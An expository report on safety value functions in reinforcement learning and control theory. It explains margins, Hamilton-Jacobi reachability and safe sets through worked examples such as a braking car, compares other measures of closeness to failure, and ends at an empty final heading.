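# Safety as distance from failure: how an agent can learn the boundary of its safe set

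## Background: agents, rewards and failure sets

In control engineering and reinforcement learning, a single value can express how safe an agent is. This value is the smallest distance the agent will ever have from a set of failure states if it does its best to stay away from them. If the best a robot vacuum cleaner can do is stop half a metre short of a staircase, its value at that moment is 0.5. If it will go over the top step whatever it does, its value is below zero. The safe set consists of all states where the value is zero or higher.

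Engineers first computed such sets for systems like aircraft and drones, whose motion they could write down in equations. More recently they have turned to reinforcement learning, which Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe in *Reinforcement Learning* as the problem of learning behaviour by trial and error in a dynamic environment. It lets an agent learn roughly where its safe set ends, even without those equations.

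### States, actions and policies

At each step the system is in some state, x. The agent picks an action, u, and the system moves to a new state.

The state describes both the agent and its surroundings. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) require only that its variables be enough to describe the system and predict its behaviour. For a cleaning robot, that means at least its position on the floor, its heading and its speed. Position alone isn't enough to predict where the robot will be next, because a parked robot and one rolling at 30 centimetres a second can be at the same spot. If a toddler is crawling around the room, the state should also include the toddler's position.

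The dynamics, x′ = f(x, u), give the next state x′ from the current state x and the action u. No real system follows such a rule exactly, so control engineers usually add a third input, the disturbance d, for whatever the model leaves out, such as a gust of wind, a worn motor or modelling error. They often assume only that d stays within certain bounds, and then plan for the worst value inside them. Reinforcement learning researchers more often use a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state. The first approach leads to a guarantee that failure never happens as long as the disturbance stays within its bounds, while the second leads to a guarantee that failure is rare. Hsu and colleagues think rare failure may be good enough for a vacuum cleaner, but they are much less comfortable with it for self-driving cars, where the dangerous events are often the improbable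 ones that a statistical assessment misses.

A model that divides time into steps also leaves out what happens between them. For example, a robot that moves at 30 centimetres a second and chooses an action ten times a second travels three centimetres between choices. Hsu and colleagues warn that a designer has to check safety between the steps as well.

A policy, π, is a rule that takes a state and returns an action or, if the policy is stochastic, a probability for each action. For a cleaning robot, "back away if the nearest edge is less than 20 centimetres off, otherwise drive straight on" is a policy. Together, the policy, the starting state and the disturbances determine the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of states that follows.

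All this assumes that the agent can observe the state, as most of the literature on safe control does. The assumption is always a simplification and sometimes a bad one, for example when a camera fails to detect a glass door.

### Reward and return

A reward r(x, u) is a number that the agent receives at each step. Designers choose it to pay for what they want done: say, one point for every step in which the robot picks up dust. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

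r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and the robot earns its point at every step forever, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A point earned fifty steps from now adds only about half a per cent as much as a point earned now. We can also read γ as the chance that the episode continues for another step. If the robot had a 90% chance of continuing after each step and was otherwise switched off for good, it would collect 10 points on average with no discounting.

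Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, as Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, set out in their survey. That is the reward-maximising policy. The expected return from a given state onwards is the value of that state, and the function that assigns each state its value is the value function. The letter J will stand for the best achievable value here, which leaves V free for safety. J satisfies a recursion that carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

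J(x) = max over u of [ r(x, u) + γ J(f(x, u)) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. If the dynamics are random, the last term becomes an average over possible next states. The dust-collecting robot's value of 10 satisfies the equation, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

The equation is useful because an algorithm can start from any guess for J and improve it by repeatedly applying the right-hand side. If the robot's value starts at 0, successive passes give 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, approaching 10. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* that discounting guarantees this improvement, because each pass cuts the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Many reinforcement learning methods do the same with sampled experience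 instead of a known f.

The recursion is additive. It sums the present reward and the future ones, so a good stretch can make up for a bad one.

### The failure set and the margin

Hsu and colleagues call a system safety-critical when avoiding certain outcomes is a hard requirement rather than one desirable feature among others. Their examples are a self-driving car, which should never leave the highway, and a robotic prosthesis, which should never force its user's joint past its range of motion. The failure set, F, contains all the states the system must never enter. Someone has to decide which states belong in F. This can be very hard, but it is easy for a staircase, where the robot has failed once its front wheels are past the top step.

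The margin, g(x), turns this yes-or-no matter into a quantity. For the cleaning robot, let g(x) be the distance in metres from the front wheels to the top step, with a minus sign once the wheels have passed it. At 80 centimetres from the drop the margin is 0.8. With the wheels ten centimetres over the edge it is −0.1. The failure set is then exactly the set of states where g(x) is below zero. (Authors differ over whether a margin of exactly zero counts as failure. Here it does not.)

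This g is a signed distance. Outside F, it is the distance to the nearest failed state; inside F, it is minus the distance to the nearest state that has not failed. Almost any failure set has a signed distance, which is why Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) can say in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* that a suitable margin function is always available. That function isn't always a natural one, though. The staircase is an easy case because failure there depends only on position. If brushing a table leg were fine but ramming it were not, failure would also depend on speed, and the designer would have to decide how many centimetres should count as equivalent to a given difference in speed.

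Failure does not have to mean a crash. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) use the example of two aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires to stay at least five miles apart horizontally. A natural margin is the horizontal distance between them in miles, minus five. At seven miles the margin is 2, and at four miles it is −1, even though the aircraft have not collided.

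Most agents can fail in several ways. Give each failure mode its own margin and take the smallest:

g(x) = min{ g₁(x), g₂(x), … }

If the robot is 0.8 metres from the stairs and 0.3 metres from the toddler, its margin is 0.3. The minimum is the right choice because it is negative exactly when at least one of the separate margins is. An average can be positive even when the robot has failed. For example, a robot 0.1 metres over the edge of the stairs and 0.9 metres from the toddler has margins of −0.1 and 0.9, which average 0.4.

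Suppose there is a third way to fail: the battery must stay below 60 °C. It is now at 48 °C, a margin of 12 degrees. With lengths in metres, the three margins are 0.8, 0.3 and 12, and the smallest is 0.3, so the toddler determines the overall margin. With lengths in centimetres, they are 80, 30 and 12, so the battery determines it, even though nothing in the room has changed. The sign of the overall margin is the same in any units, because multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. The sign therefore shows whether a state has failed, while the size depends on the units and, with several failure modes, on how the designer weighs one against another. A margin of 2 is not "twice as safe" as a margin of 1 in any sense that still holds when the scale changes.

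The margin function can vary in more than its units. Bansal and colleagues allow any function that has the right sign everywhere and is Lipschitz, meaning that it never changes faster than some fixed rate as the state changes. Akametalu and colleagues use a signed distance clipped to lie between −L and L. They usually set L to the largest distance that occurs in the problem, so the clipping has no effect. With a cap of one metre, a robot one metre from the stairs and a robot six metres away would have the same margin, but its sign would still be correct. The Lipschitz condition rules out a function that is 1 everywhere outside F and −1 inside. That function has the correct sign, but it jumps at the edge and so gives no warning that the agent is approaching F.

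Papers in this field use different signs for danger. *CrossSafe* (2026), on safety for robots with different bodies, follows the same convention as this report, in which negative values mean failure. Ganai and colleagues use a function that is positive in the failure set and zero everywhere else. Flipping its sign makes failure negative but does not produce a distance, because a robot five centimetres from the stairs and one five metres away would both get a value of zero.

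### Where the idea comes from

Replacing a yes-or-no question with a distance goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who worked alongside Bellman at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s and pioneered the study of differential games, in which opposing players steer a continuously moving system. Isaacs called the question of whether a pursuer catches an evader a game of kind, and the question of how close the pursuer gets a game of degree. He showed that the second can be used to solve the first, because comparing the closest approach with the capture radius shows who won, and the strategies that are optimal for the distance are also optimal for capture. The game becomes a safety problem when the evader is a controller and the pursuer is the worst possible disturbance. Viability theory, which dates from the 1970s and takes its name from the work of Jean-Pierre Aubin, defines the same sets differently,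 as the states from which a system can stay within its constraints forever.

Control engineers turned this into a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the type of differential equation it solves. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, gave an algorithm and a proof that the solution of one such equation marks out the states from which the adversary can force the outcome. Applications followed in aircraft landing and aerial refuelling, among others. The standard method stores a value at every point of a grid over the state space, and with 100 grid points per variable, six variables already need a trillion points. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables, which is too few for most robots and explains the appeal of learning. Akametalu and colleagues (2018) discounted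 the problem so that iteration converges from any starting guess. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, carried the idea over to reinforcement learning and tested it on simulated systems of up to 18 state variables. Researchers are still fixing problems in the connection between the two fields. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a new recursion meant to keep the learned values faithful to the original ones.

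### Two questions

The margin describes only one instant. A robot 80 centimetres from the stairs has a margin of 0.8 whether it is parked or rolling at full speed towards the drop, although only the moving robot is in danger. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic problem of safety-critical control is that actions that break no constraint now can still lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. Extending "distance to failure" to cover the whole future therefore requires specifying what it measures and whose behaviour it assumes.

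The other question is how learning the distance to failure differs from learning to earn reward, and whether a designer could get the same result just by choosing the reward well. Fisac's lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning* formulates the agent's problem as maximising the expected discounted sum of rewards while keeping the smallest margin over all time at or above zero. The sum includes every moment of the trajectory, whereas the condition depends only on the worst one.

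## The closest approach to failure over time, and the safe set it defines

Extending the margin from a single state to the whole future gives the safety value, the smallest margin the agent will ever meet if it does its best to stay clear of failure:

V(x) = max over π of [ min over t ≥ 0 of g(xₜ) ], starting from x₀ = x

A policy π that starts in state x produces a trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂, …, and every state on that trajectory has a margin. The formula's inner minimum is the smallest of these margins, which is the closest the trajectory comes to failure. The outer maximum is the largest value of this minimum that any policy achieves from x.

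Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner near a staircase has only two policies. Under the first policy, its margins are 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and then 0.6 forever. Under the second, they are 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5 forever. The smallest margins are 0.1 and 0.5, so V is 0.5. The first policy ends up further from the stairs, but it doesn't determine V because it passes much closer to them on the way.

Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, define the value in the same way, but over a finite horizon. A longer horizon can lower the value but never raise it, because the minimum is taken over more moments. Ganai and colleagues point out that if the value converges as the horizon grows, it depends only on the state and not on time. Here, V means that converged value.

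V divides the states into two regions with an edge between them:

- The safe set contains every state where V is at least zero. From each of them, some policy avoids failure forever.
- The boundary is the edge of the safe set, where V is exactly zero and the best policy only just avoids failure.
- The unavoidable-failure region contains every state where V is below zero. From there, every policy ends in failure.

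In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) call the safe set by its older name, the viability kernel. They note that a trajectory can stay inside it forever, but fails within a finite time once it leaves. The unavoidable-failure region is usually called the backward reachable tube of the failure set. Bansal and colleagues reserve "backward reachable set" for the states that can end up in failure exactly when the horizon runs out, while the tube counts failure at any moment up to the horizon. If a car clips a cone after two seconds and is clear of it by the fifth, its starting state is in the five-second tube but not in the five-second set.

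### The braking car

A car is d metres from a wall and driving straight at it at v metres per second. It can brake at up to 5 m/s² but cannot steer. The state is the pair (d, v), and the margin is d.

The best way to stay clear of the wall is to brake as hard as possible at once. The car then stops after v/5 seconds. Its average speed until then is v/2, so it covers v/2 × v/5 = v²/10 metres. The distance to the wall shrinks until the car stops and doesn't change afterwards, which means that the smallest margin is the one at standstill:

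V = d − v²/10

At 30 metres and 10 m/s, the car needs 10 metres to stop, so V is 20. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, it needs 40 metres, so V is −10 and the car will crash whatever the driver does. Under full braking, it reaches the wall after two seconds, still moving at 10 m/s, and its margin is positive until then. The car starts 30 metres from the wall in both cases, so present distance alone doesn't determine whether a state is safe.

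The boundary is the curve d = v²/10. It lies 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, 40 metres at 20 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s. If a car on this curve, at 40 metres and 20 m/s, brakes fully for one second, it will be 22.5 metres from the wall at 15 m/s, and V will still be zero. If it keeps braking, it follows the boundary until it stops with its bumper touching the wall. If the driver waits a tenth of a second before braking, the car moves two metres closer at full speed, V drops to −2 and the car can no longer stop in time.

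An agent well inside the safe set has more freedom. The car at 30 metres and 10 m/s can hold its speed for two seconds before it has to brake, and V falls from 20 to 0 in that time. If it braked fully from the start, V would stay at 20 even as the distance to the wall shrank. Agents learn V with a recursion that relies on this link between the value of a state and the value of the best state that can follow it.

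### Three sets that are easy to confuse

"Safe" can refer to any of three sets of states. The largest contains every state that has not failed, which for the car means every state with d at or above zero. The second, the safe set, contains the states from which some policy avoids failure forever. The third contains the states from which one particular policy avoids failure.

Consider a cautious-sounding policy that always brakes at half strength, 2.5 m/s². It needs v²/5 metres to stop, twice as many as full braking.

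| Car, 30 m from the wall | Margin now | Final margin at half braking | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| at 10 m/s | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| at 15 m/s | 30 | −15 | 7.5 |
| at 20 m/s | 30 | −50 | −10 |

None of the three cars has failed yet. The car at 10 m/s can stop in time with half braking. The car at 15 m/s crashes under the half-braking policy, although full braking would stop it with 7.5 metres to spare. The car at 20 m/s crashes under every policy.

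The states from which a particular policy avoids failure all lie in the safe set, because the safe set contains every state from which at least one policy avoids failure. No state in the safe set has already failed, because avoiding failure at every moment includes the first. It follows that the smallest margin under a given policy is never more than V, and V is never more than g.

The terms in the literature are easy to confuse. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, call the states that have not failed the "safe set". They also describe a "feasible set" for each policy and a largest feasible set that contains them all. The distinction matters in one of their experiments, where they trained policies for a braking car like this one with five reinforcement learning methods and tested each policy from the same 15 starting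 states. Two of the policies stopped in time from all 15, so a safe policy existed for every start. The other three each broke the stopping condition from at least one start, and a better policy would have avoided those failures.

Checking a single policy only requires following its trajectories, with no search over alternatives. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) does this for robots whose motion follows a fixed rule, and proves that the resulting set is the largest part of the collision-free region that the robot never leaves under that rule. Designers can also pick one emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and count a state as safe if the manoeuvre works from there. According to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of backup plans for self-driving cars, this set is generally smaller than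 the true safe set. It can leave out states that a better manoeuvre could rescue, but as long as the model is right, it never includes a state where failure is unavoidable.

The opposite mistake, treating every state that has not failed as safe, is the dangerous one. Massiani and colleagues warn that a controller that checks only whether its next step breaks a constraint may eventually reach a state where every available action breaks one.

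### Adding a worst-case disturbance

So far the car's brakes have always delivered exactly what the driver asked for. Suppose instead that, on a patchy road, full braking may give anything between 4 and 5 m/s². The usual way to handle this is to imagine an adversary who picks the disturbance that does the most harm:

V(x) = max over π of [ min over disturbances and over t ≥ 0 of g(xₜ) ]

For the car, the worst disturbance is always the weakest braking. At 4 m/s², the stopping distance is v²/8, so V = d − v²/8. A car at 50 metres and 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop on a good road, which makes V = 10. In the worst case it needs all 50, so V is 0 and the boundary of the safe set moves to the car's current state.

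In other problems, it matters who moves first. Suppose a robot is crossing a narrow plank while gusts push it left or right, and it can push back just as hard. It could cancel every gust if it knew them all in advance, but if it had to fix all its own pushes in advance, some sequence of gusts would throw it off. Real controllers fall between these extremes because they can react to past disturbances but cannot foresee future ones. In the convention that Bansal and colleagues describe, the adversary (here, the wind) sees the control applied at each instant and may respond to it, but cannot anticipate later controls. The convention gives the adversary this advantage, even though real wind does not respond to the robot, because one of the possible disturbances will be the worst for whatever action the robot has just taken.

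Applied papers are sometimes careless about this. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define the unavoidable-failure region as the states where one disturbance causes failure under every control. They then describe its complement as the states where one control prevents failure under every disturbance. The robot on the plank fits neither description, because it could cancel any sequence of gusts it knew in advance, but no single sequence of pushes works against all of them.

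An adversary also changes the meaning of "unavoidable". *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes the region as the states from which the worst disturbance can force the system into failure regardless of the control. That disturbance may not occur. A car 45 metres from the wall at 20 m/s has a worst-case value of −5, but it will stop five metres short if its brakes deliver their full 5 m/s². A negative worst-case value therefore means that no policy can guarantee safety. Preparing for the worst case also shrinks the safe set, and Ganai and colleagues warn that it can make an agent excessively conservative.

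When there is an adversary, a value of exactly zero doesn't always settle whether the controller can avoid failure, as Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) show in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. In their example, a point drifts steadily towards a single forbidden spot. The controller can push it sideways with any strength up to a limit, while the disturbance must always push at full strength, either left or right. By switching quickly between the two, the disturbance can bring the point arbitrarily close to the spot, so the value is zero. But it can never cancel the controller's push exactly, so the controller can always avoid a hit. The standard theorem wrongly counts this state as lost. Hirsch and colleagues give the conditions that rule out such cases. One is that touching an obstacle counts as failure, so that only a value strictly above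 zero is safe. They don't think practitioners need to worry much, which seems right, since a plan for a real car should leave some space between the car and a wall anyway.

### What the sign and the size show

The sign of V shows whether the agent can still avoid failure. V is at least zero exactly when some policy keeps g at or above zero forever, so its sign, like the margin's, doesn't depend on the designer's choice of scale.

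The size of V measures how much room the best policy leaves at its tightest moment, in the units of the margin. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) describes such values as encoding a state's "relative degree of safety". The word "relative" fits because the values depend on how the margin is measured. Replacing the margin d with another measure that rises whenever d rises and is zero at the same place changes the values but keeps states in the same order of safety. Using d³, for example, turns every V into V³. With several failure modes, changing the relative weights the designer gives them can change the order too.

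The size of V gives only the closest approach to failure. A parked car 20 metres from the wall has V = 20, and so does the car at 30 metres and 10 m/s, but only the moving car has to brake to avoid a crash. V also doesn't measure how much can go wrong before the agent fails. On a good road, the car at 50 metres and 20 m/s and a car at 20 metres and 10 m/s both have V = 10, but the first needs at least 4 m/s² of braking to stop in time and the second needs only 2.5 m/s². V doesn't measure time to failure or the probability of failure either.

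When the value is negative, its size depends on how the model treats what happens after failure. The value of −10 for the car at 30 metres and 20 m/s assumes that the equations of motion continue through the wall, so that the car "stops" ten metres behind it. If the model halted the car at the wall, the margin would never fall below zero, and a crash would get the same value as stopping right at the wall. If the equations do continue, a negative value can help a driver who can no longer avoid the crash make it less severe, because it determines the lowest possible speed at impact. For this car, that speed is the square root of −10V, which is 10 m/s when V is −10 and 5 m/s when V is −2.5.

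### Why the value does not depend on the task

V depends only on the failure set, through g, and the dynamics, including which actions the agent can take and how strong the disturbances may be. It does not depend on a destination, deadline or reward, so a taxi and an ambulance with the same brakes, on the same road and facing the same wall, have the same V in the same state. Massiani and colleagues call this kind of value function "completely agnostic in the task formulation". Engineers can therefore compute it once and combine it with any controller.

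The boundary of the safe set does not depend on the task policy, although the policy can affect how much time the agent spends near it. For example, a driver in a hurry will spend more time near the boundary than a patient one.

The boundary of the safe set moves when the dynamics or the failure set change. When rain cuts the available braking from 5 to 4 m/s², the boundary at 20 m/s moves from 40 metres to 50. If the car could also steer, some states with negative V would become safe, because it could go around the wall. Engineers usually compute the set once before deployment and look values up while the robot is running. Weekly and Bayen regard this as a serious weakness, because the stored values can be wrong if the road, the obstacles or the load have changed since then.

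### Why exact computation stops at about six variables

The braking car has a formula for V, but for most systems engineers have to use the grid method mentioned earlier. The algorithm first sets the value at each grid point to the margin there, then works backwards in time. At each step it lowers the value wherever even the best action leads towards lower values, and it stops when the values no longer change or it reaches the end of the time horizon.

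A grid with M points for each of n variables has Mⁿ points, so four variables with 100 points each need 100 million. *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances* (2016) reports that a full computation of that size took 12.7 hours and 97 gigabytes of memory.

Better software has helped. Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) wrote a library called *OptimizedDP* that solved a three-variable problem, with 100 grid points per variable, in about half a second on a desktop processor. A six-variable problem took 24 hours with only 25 points per variable. They consider six variables the practical limit for a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Their six-variable grid has 244 million points. A seventh variable would raise that to 6.1 billion, and a single copy of the grid would take up 24 gigabytes at four bytes per value.

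A coarser grid saves memory but makes the boundary less precise. If 25 points cover speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, neighbouring points are 1.25 m/s apart. The braking car's stopping distance differs by more than seven metres between the top two speeds.

Graphics processors have made small problems much faster to solve. Weekly and Bayen solve a four-variable pursuit problem with 31 points per variable in 16 milliseconds, fast enough to recompute the whole set while a robot is moving. With 51 points per variable it takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times the time available to a controller that updates 30 times a second. They say that the exponential growth with the number of variables is "unchanged by this work". Six variables with 51 points each would require 17.6 billion points, and storing one copy would take about 70 gigabytes, while the workstation card they used has 20 gigabytes.

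Some larger systems can still be solved because they can be split into smaller ones. Bansal and colleagues describe a drone model with ten variables whose sets researchers could compute exactly by solving several low-dimensional problems and combining the results. This works only when the variables influence one another in the right way. One of Feng and colleagues' test cases is a drone with 13 variables. A full grid with only ten points per variable would have ten trillion points.

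The remaining methods do not use a full grid. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) replaces it with randomly sampled trajectories, so memory grows in proportion to the number of variables and samples. Feng and colleagues train a neural network to approximate V and have applied this method to a system with 40 variables. Such a network can store V in a modest amount of memory, but its values are estimates, so it may assign a value slightly above zero to a state from which failure is already certain.

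## Other ways to measure how close failure is

The safety value measures closeness to failure as a distance. Engineers also measure it as the time left before failure, the probability of failure, the share of actions that are still safe, the size of the smallest disturbance that would cause failure, or a score for how well a trajectory satisfies a written rule. These measures can rank the same two states in opposite orders.

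Two copies of the braking car, which can brake at up to 5 m/s² and has V = d − v²/10, are heading for the wall. One is 50 metres away at 20 m/s, and the other is 8 metres away at 2 m/s.

| Measure | 50 m, 20 m/s | 8 m, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Safety value | 10 m | 7.6 m |
| Time to collision at constant speed | 2.5 s | 4 s |
| Time left before full braking must start | 0.5 s | 3.8 s |
| Share of full braking needed to stop | 80% | 5% |
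| Share of actions that are safe, with one decision per second | 53% | 100% |

Both cars can stop in time. The faster car can stop further from the wall, so it is safer by closest approach, but it is less safe by every other measure in the table.

### Time to failure

The time to failure is the first moment at which the margin is negative:

T(x) = min { t ≥ 0 : g(xₜ) < 0 }, or infinity if that never happens

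This time depends on what the agent does. Under the best policy it is infinite everywhere in the safe set, so it can't rank safe states. Engineers therefore usually assume simpler behaviour. The best-known example is time to collision, which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to work by Hayward in 1972. For a car heading toward a wall at constant speed, it is d/v.

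No single time to collision separates safe states from unsafe ones. On the boundary of the safe set, d = v²/10, so the time to collision is v/10, which is one second at 10 m/s and three seconds at 30 m/s. An alarm set to go off below two seconds would stay silent for a car 75 metres from the wall at 30 m/s, which has 2.5 seconds left but needs 90 metres to stop. It would go off for a car 7.5 metres away at 5 m/s, which can stop with five metres to spare. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, warns that a time to collision must be interpreted in light of what the vehicle can do.

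The review also covers time to brake, the time left before braking can no longer prevent the collision. For this car it equals V/v, because each second at constant speed reduces the safety value V by v metres. So it is positive exactly when V is, but it ranks the two cars in the opposite order from V.

Measures based on time can also be hard to learn. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, considered judging danger by the number of steps a safety policy needs to return to a set of desirable states. That number is finite if the policy can return and infinite if failure is certain. A neural network is a continuous function and smooths over this jump, so it may treat a state where failure is certain as recoverable. They therefore added a continuous measure of distance to failure.

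Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, get a bound on the time from ordinary rewards instead. Their agent earns 1 for every step without failure and −1/(1 − γ) when it fails, where failure includes entering a region in which its learned model is unreliable. If Q is the expected return, then:

expected time to failure ≥ log_γ [ (1 − (1 − γ)Q) / 2 ]

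With γ = 0.99, Q lies between −100 and 100. A value of 0 guarantees an expected time of at least 69 steps.

### Probability of failure within a horizon

When the dynamics are random, we can ask how likely the agent is to fail within the next T steps if it acts as safely as possible:

p(x) = min over π of Pr[ g(xₜ) < 0 for some t ≤ T ]

Many papers estimate this probability for one particular policy instead of the best one. For example, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a network to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will avoid failure over the next stretch of time.

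A safety value doesn't measure this probability. Suppose one road in a hundred is icy, and full braking there gives only 2 m/s². The car, 50 metres from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, would need 100 metres to stop on ice, so it has a 1% chance of crashing and a worst-case safety value of −50. If only one road in a million were icy, the chance of a crash would be 10,000 times smaller, but the worst-case value would still be −50. *EigenSafe* (2025) notes that values from reachability analysis do not inherently correspond to the actual probability of staying safe. But the probability doesn't measure how close the car came to the wall, since stopping a centimetre from it and stopping ten metres from it both count as no failure.

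A designer who uses probabilities has to choose a horizon and an acceptable risk, δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common requirement, that the agent stay within the permitted states for the whole horizon with probability at least 1 − δ. The choice of horizon matters a great deal, since an agent with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. Eisele and colleagues define their safe set over a finite horizon because they cannot make any claim about an infinite one if the noise has no upper limit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) is stricter and requires that failure never happen, though it still measures task performance on average.

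### The share of actions that keep the agent safe

Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, measure safety by how many of the agent's present actions lead to another state in the safe set:

Λ(x) = volume of { u : V(f(x, u)) ≥ 0 }

If there are finitely many actions, the volume is a count. Dividing it by the volume of all available actions gives the share. In a toy example, a spaceship hovers above the ground, and gravity is stronger at lower altitudes. At each step, the spaceship can fire its thrusters at one of two levels or leave them off and fall. In the most precarious safe state, only one of these three actions avoids an eventual crash.

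The share depends on how often the agent can act. If the car at 50 metres and 20 m/s chooses its braking once a second, it must choose at least 2.34 m/s² now, so 53% of its braking range is safe. If it chooses ten times a second, any braking in its range is safe for the next tenth of a second, so the share is 100%.

An advantage of this measure is that an agent can learn it without a margin function, by observing after each action whether it has failed. Heim and colleagues estimated the measure with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty of its estimates. Among the actions that were probably safe, the agent tried those it was least sure about. On a continuous version of the spaceship, the estimate was nearly correct after 250 samples, with a failure rate of 8%. On a simple model of a running robot, the failure rate was also 8% after 500 samples. Both problems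 had only one state variable and one action variable, and the researchers call scaling to more dimensions a key challenge.

A state with many safe actions can still be close to failure if most of those actions lead to states with very few. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, give an example in which two routes have the same total number of safe actions along the way, although one offers more chances to avoid a bad state. They instead propose adding up the entropy of the agent's policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. A policy can keep its entropy high only if the actions it takes leave it with many safe options later.

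*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) mentions an emergency braking system that computes which steering, braking and accelerating manoeuvres would still avoid a collision, and brakes only when none are left.

### The smallest disturbance that would cause failure

Let V_r be the worst-case safety value when disturbances can be no larger than r. The agent's tolerance is then the largest disturbance it can always withstand:

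R(x) = max { r : V_r(x) ≥ 0 }

The tolerance is the largest limit on disturbances at which none of them can cause failure. If the disturbance is a loss of braking, a car that can normally brake at 5 m/s² has a tolerance of 5 − v²/(2d), where v is its speed and d is its distance from the obstacle. The car at 50 metres and 20 m/s can lose 1 m/s², or 20% of its braking, while the car at 8 metres and 2 m/s can lose 95%.

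Car engineers often use the share of braking needed, called the brake threat number, rather than the share that can be lost. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), a value of 0 means no threat and a value above 1 means that braking can no longer prevent a collision. The paper's tests required the number to stay below 0.8, which is exactly the faster car's value if we ignore the time its brakes take to build up force. Another criterion was a time to collision above one second, which this car easily meets.

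The ranking depends on the kind of disturbance. Suppose the brakes work perfectly, but the wall may be closer than the sensors indicate. The faster car can tolerate an error of 10 metres and the slower one 7.6 metres, so the faster car is now safer. For this kind of error, the smallest error that causes a crash equals the safety value.

Researchers can estimate the tolerance of a trained policy by adding noise until the policy fails. Massiani and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 90 degrees of upright but earned more reward for leaning towards 40 degrees. They trained policies without noise, giving some a larger bonus for entropy, and then added random noise to the actions. With noise of up to half the maximum action, policies trained with a small bonus avoided failure in 16% of episodes, compared with all episodes for policies trained with a bonus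 five times as large. The larger bonus made the pendulum stay closer to upright, which reduced its reward. In a similar test with a hopping robot, some policies became robust by standing still.

### Robustness scores for written rules

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about what happens over time, such as "always stay on the road" or "eventually reach the charger". A robustness score measures how well a trajectory follows such a rule, and it is negative if the trajectory breaks the rule. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes the score as approximately the signed distance by which the trajectory could change before it switched between following the rule and breaking it. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) notes that the usual way of computing the score underestimates the true distance,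 so the score is cautious for a trajectory that follows the rule.

So, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, give the standard way to build up the score:

- For "always", take the smallest score over time.
- For "eventually", take the largest score over time.
- For "A and B", take the smaller of the two scores.
- For "not A", reverse the sign.

The score for "always stay out of the failure set" is therefore the smallest margin on the trajectory. A state's safety value is the best score any policy can achieve from that state. If the faster car brakes at 4.5 m/s², it stops 5.6 metres from the wall, so its trajectory scores 5.6, even though its safety value at the start was 10.

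Rules can also include a task. Suppose the car must never hit the wall and must eventually get within five metres of it. If it stops s metres away, the two parts score s and 5 − s, and the overall score is the smaller of the two, so the best place to stop is 2.5 metres from the wall. Both cars can stop there, so the best score is 2.5 from either state.

A policy that picks any action with the highest achievable score may never complete its task. In an example from So and colleagues, a system has two states, 0 and 1, can move to either at any step, and must eventually reach state 1. Waiting in state 0 never lowers the highest achievable score, because the system can always move later, so the policy may wait forever and break the rule.

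### An agent that learns how near unsafe states are

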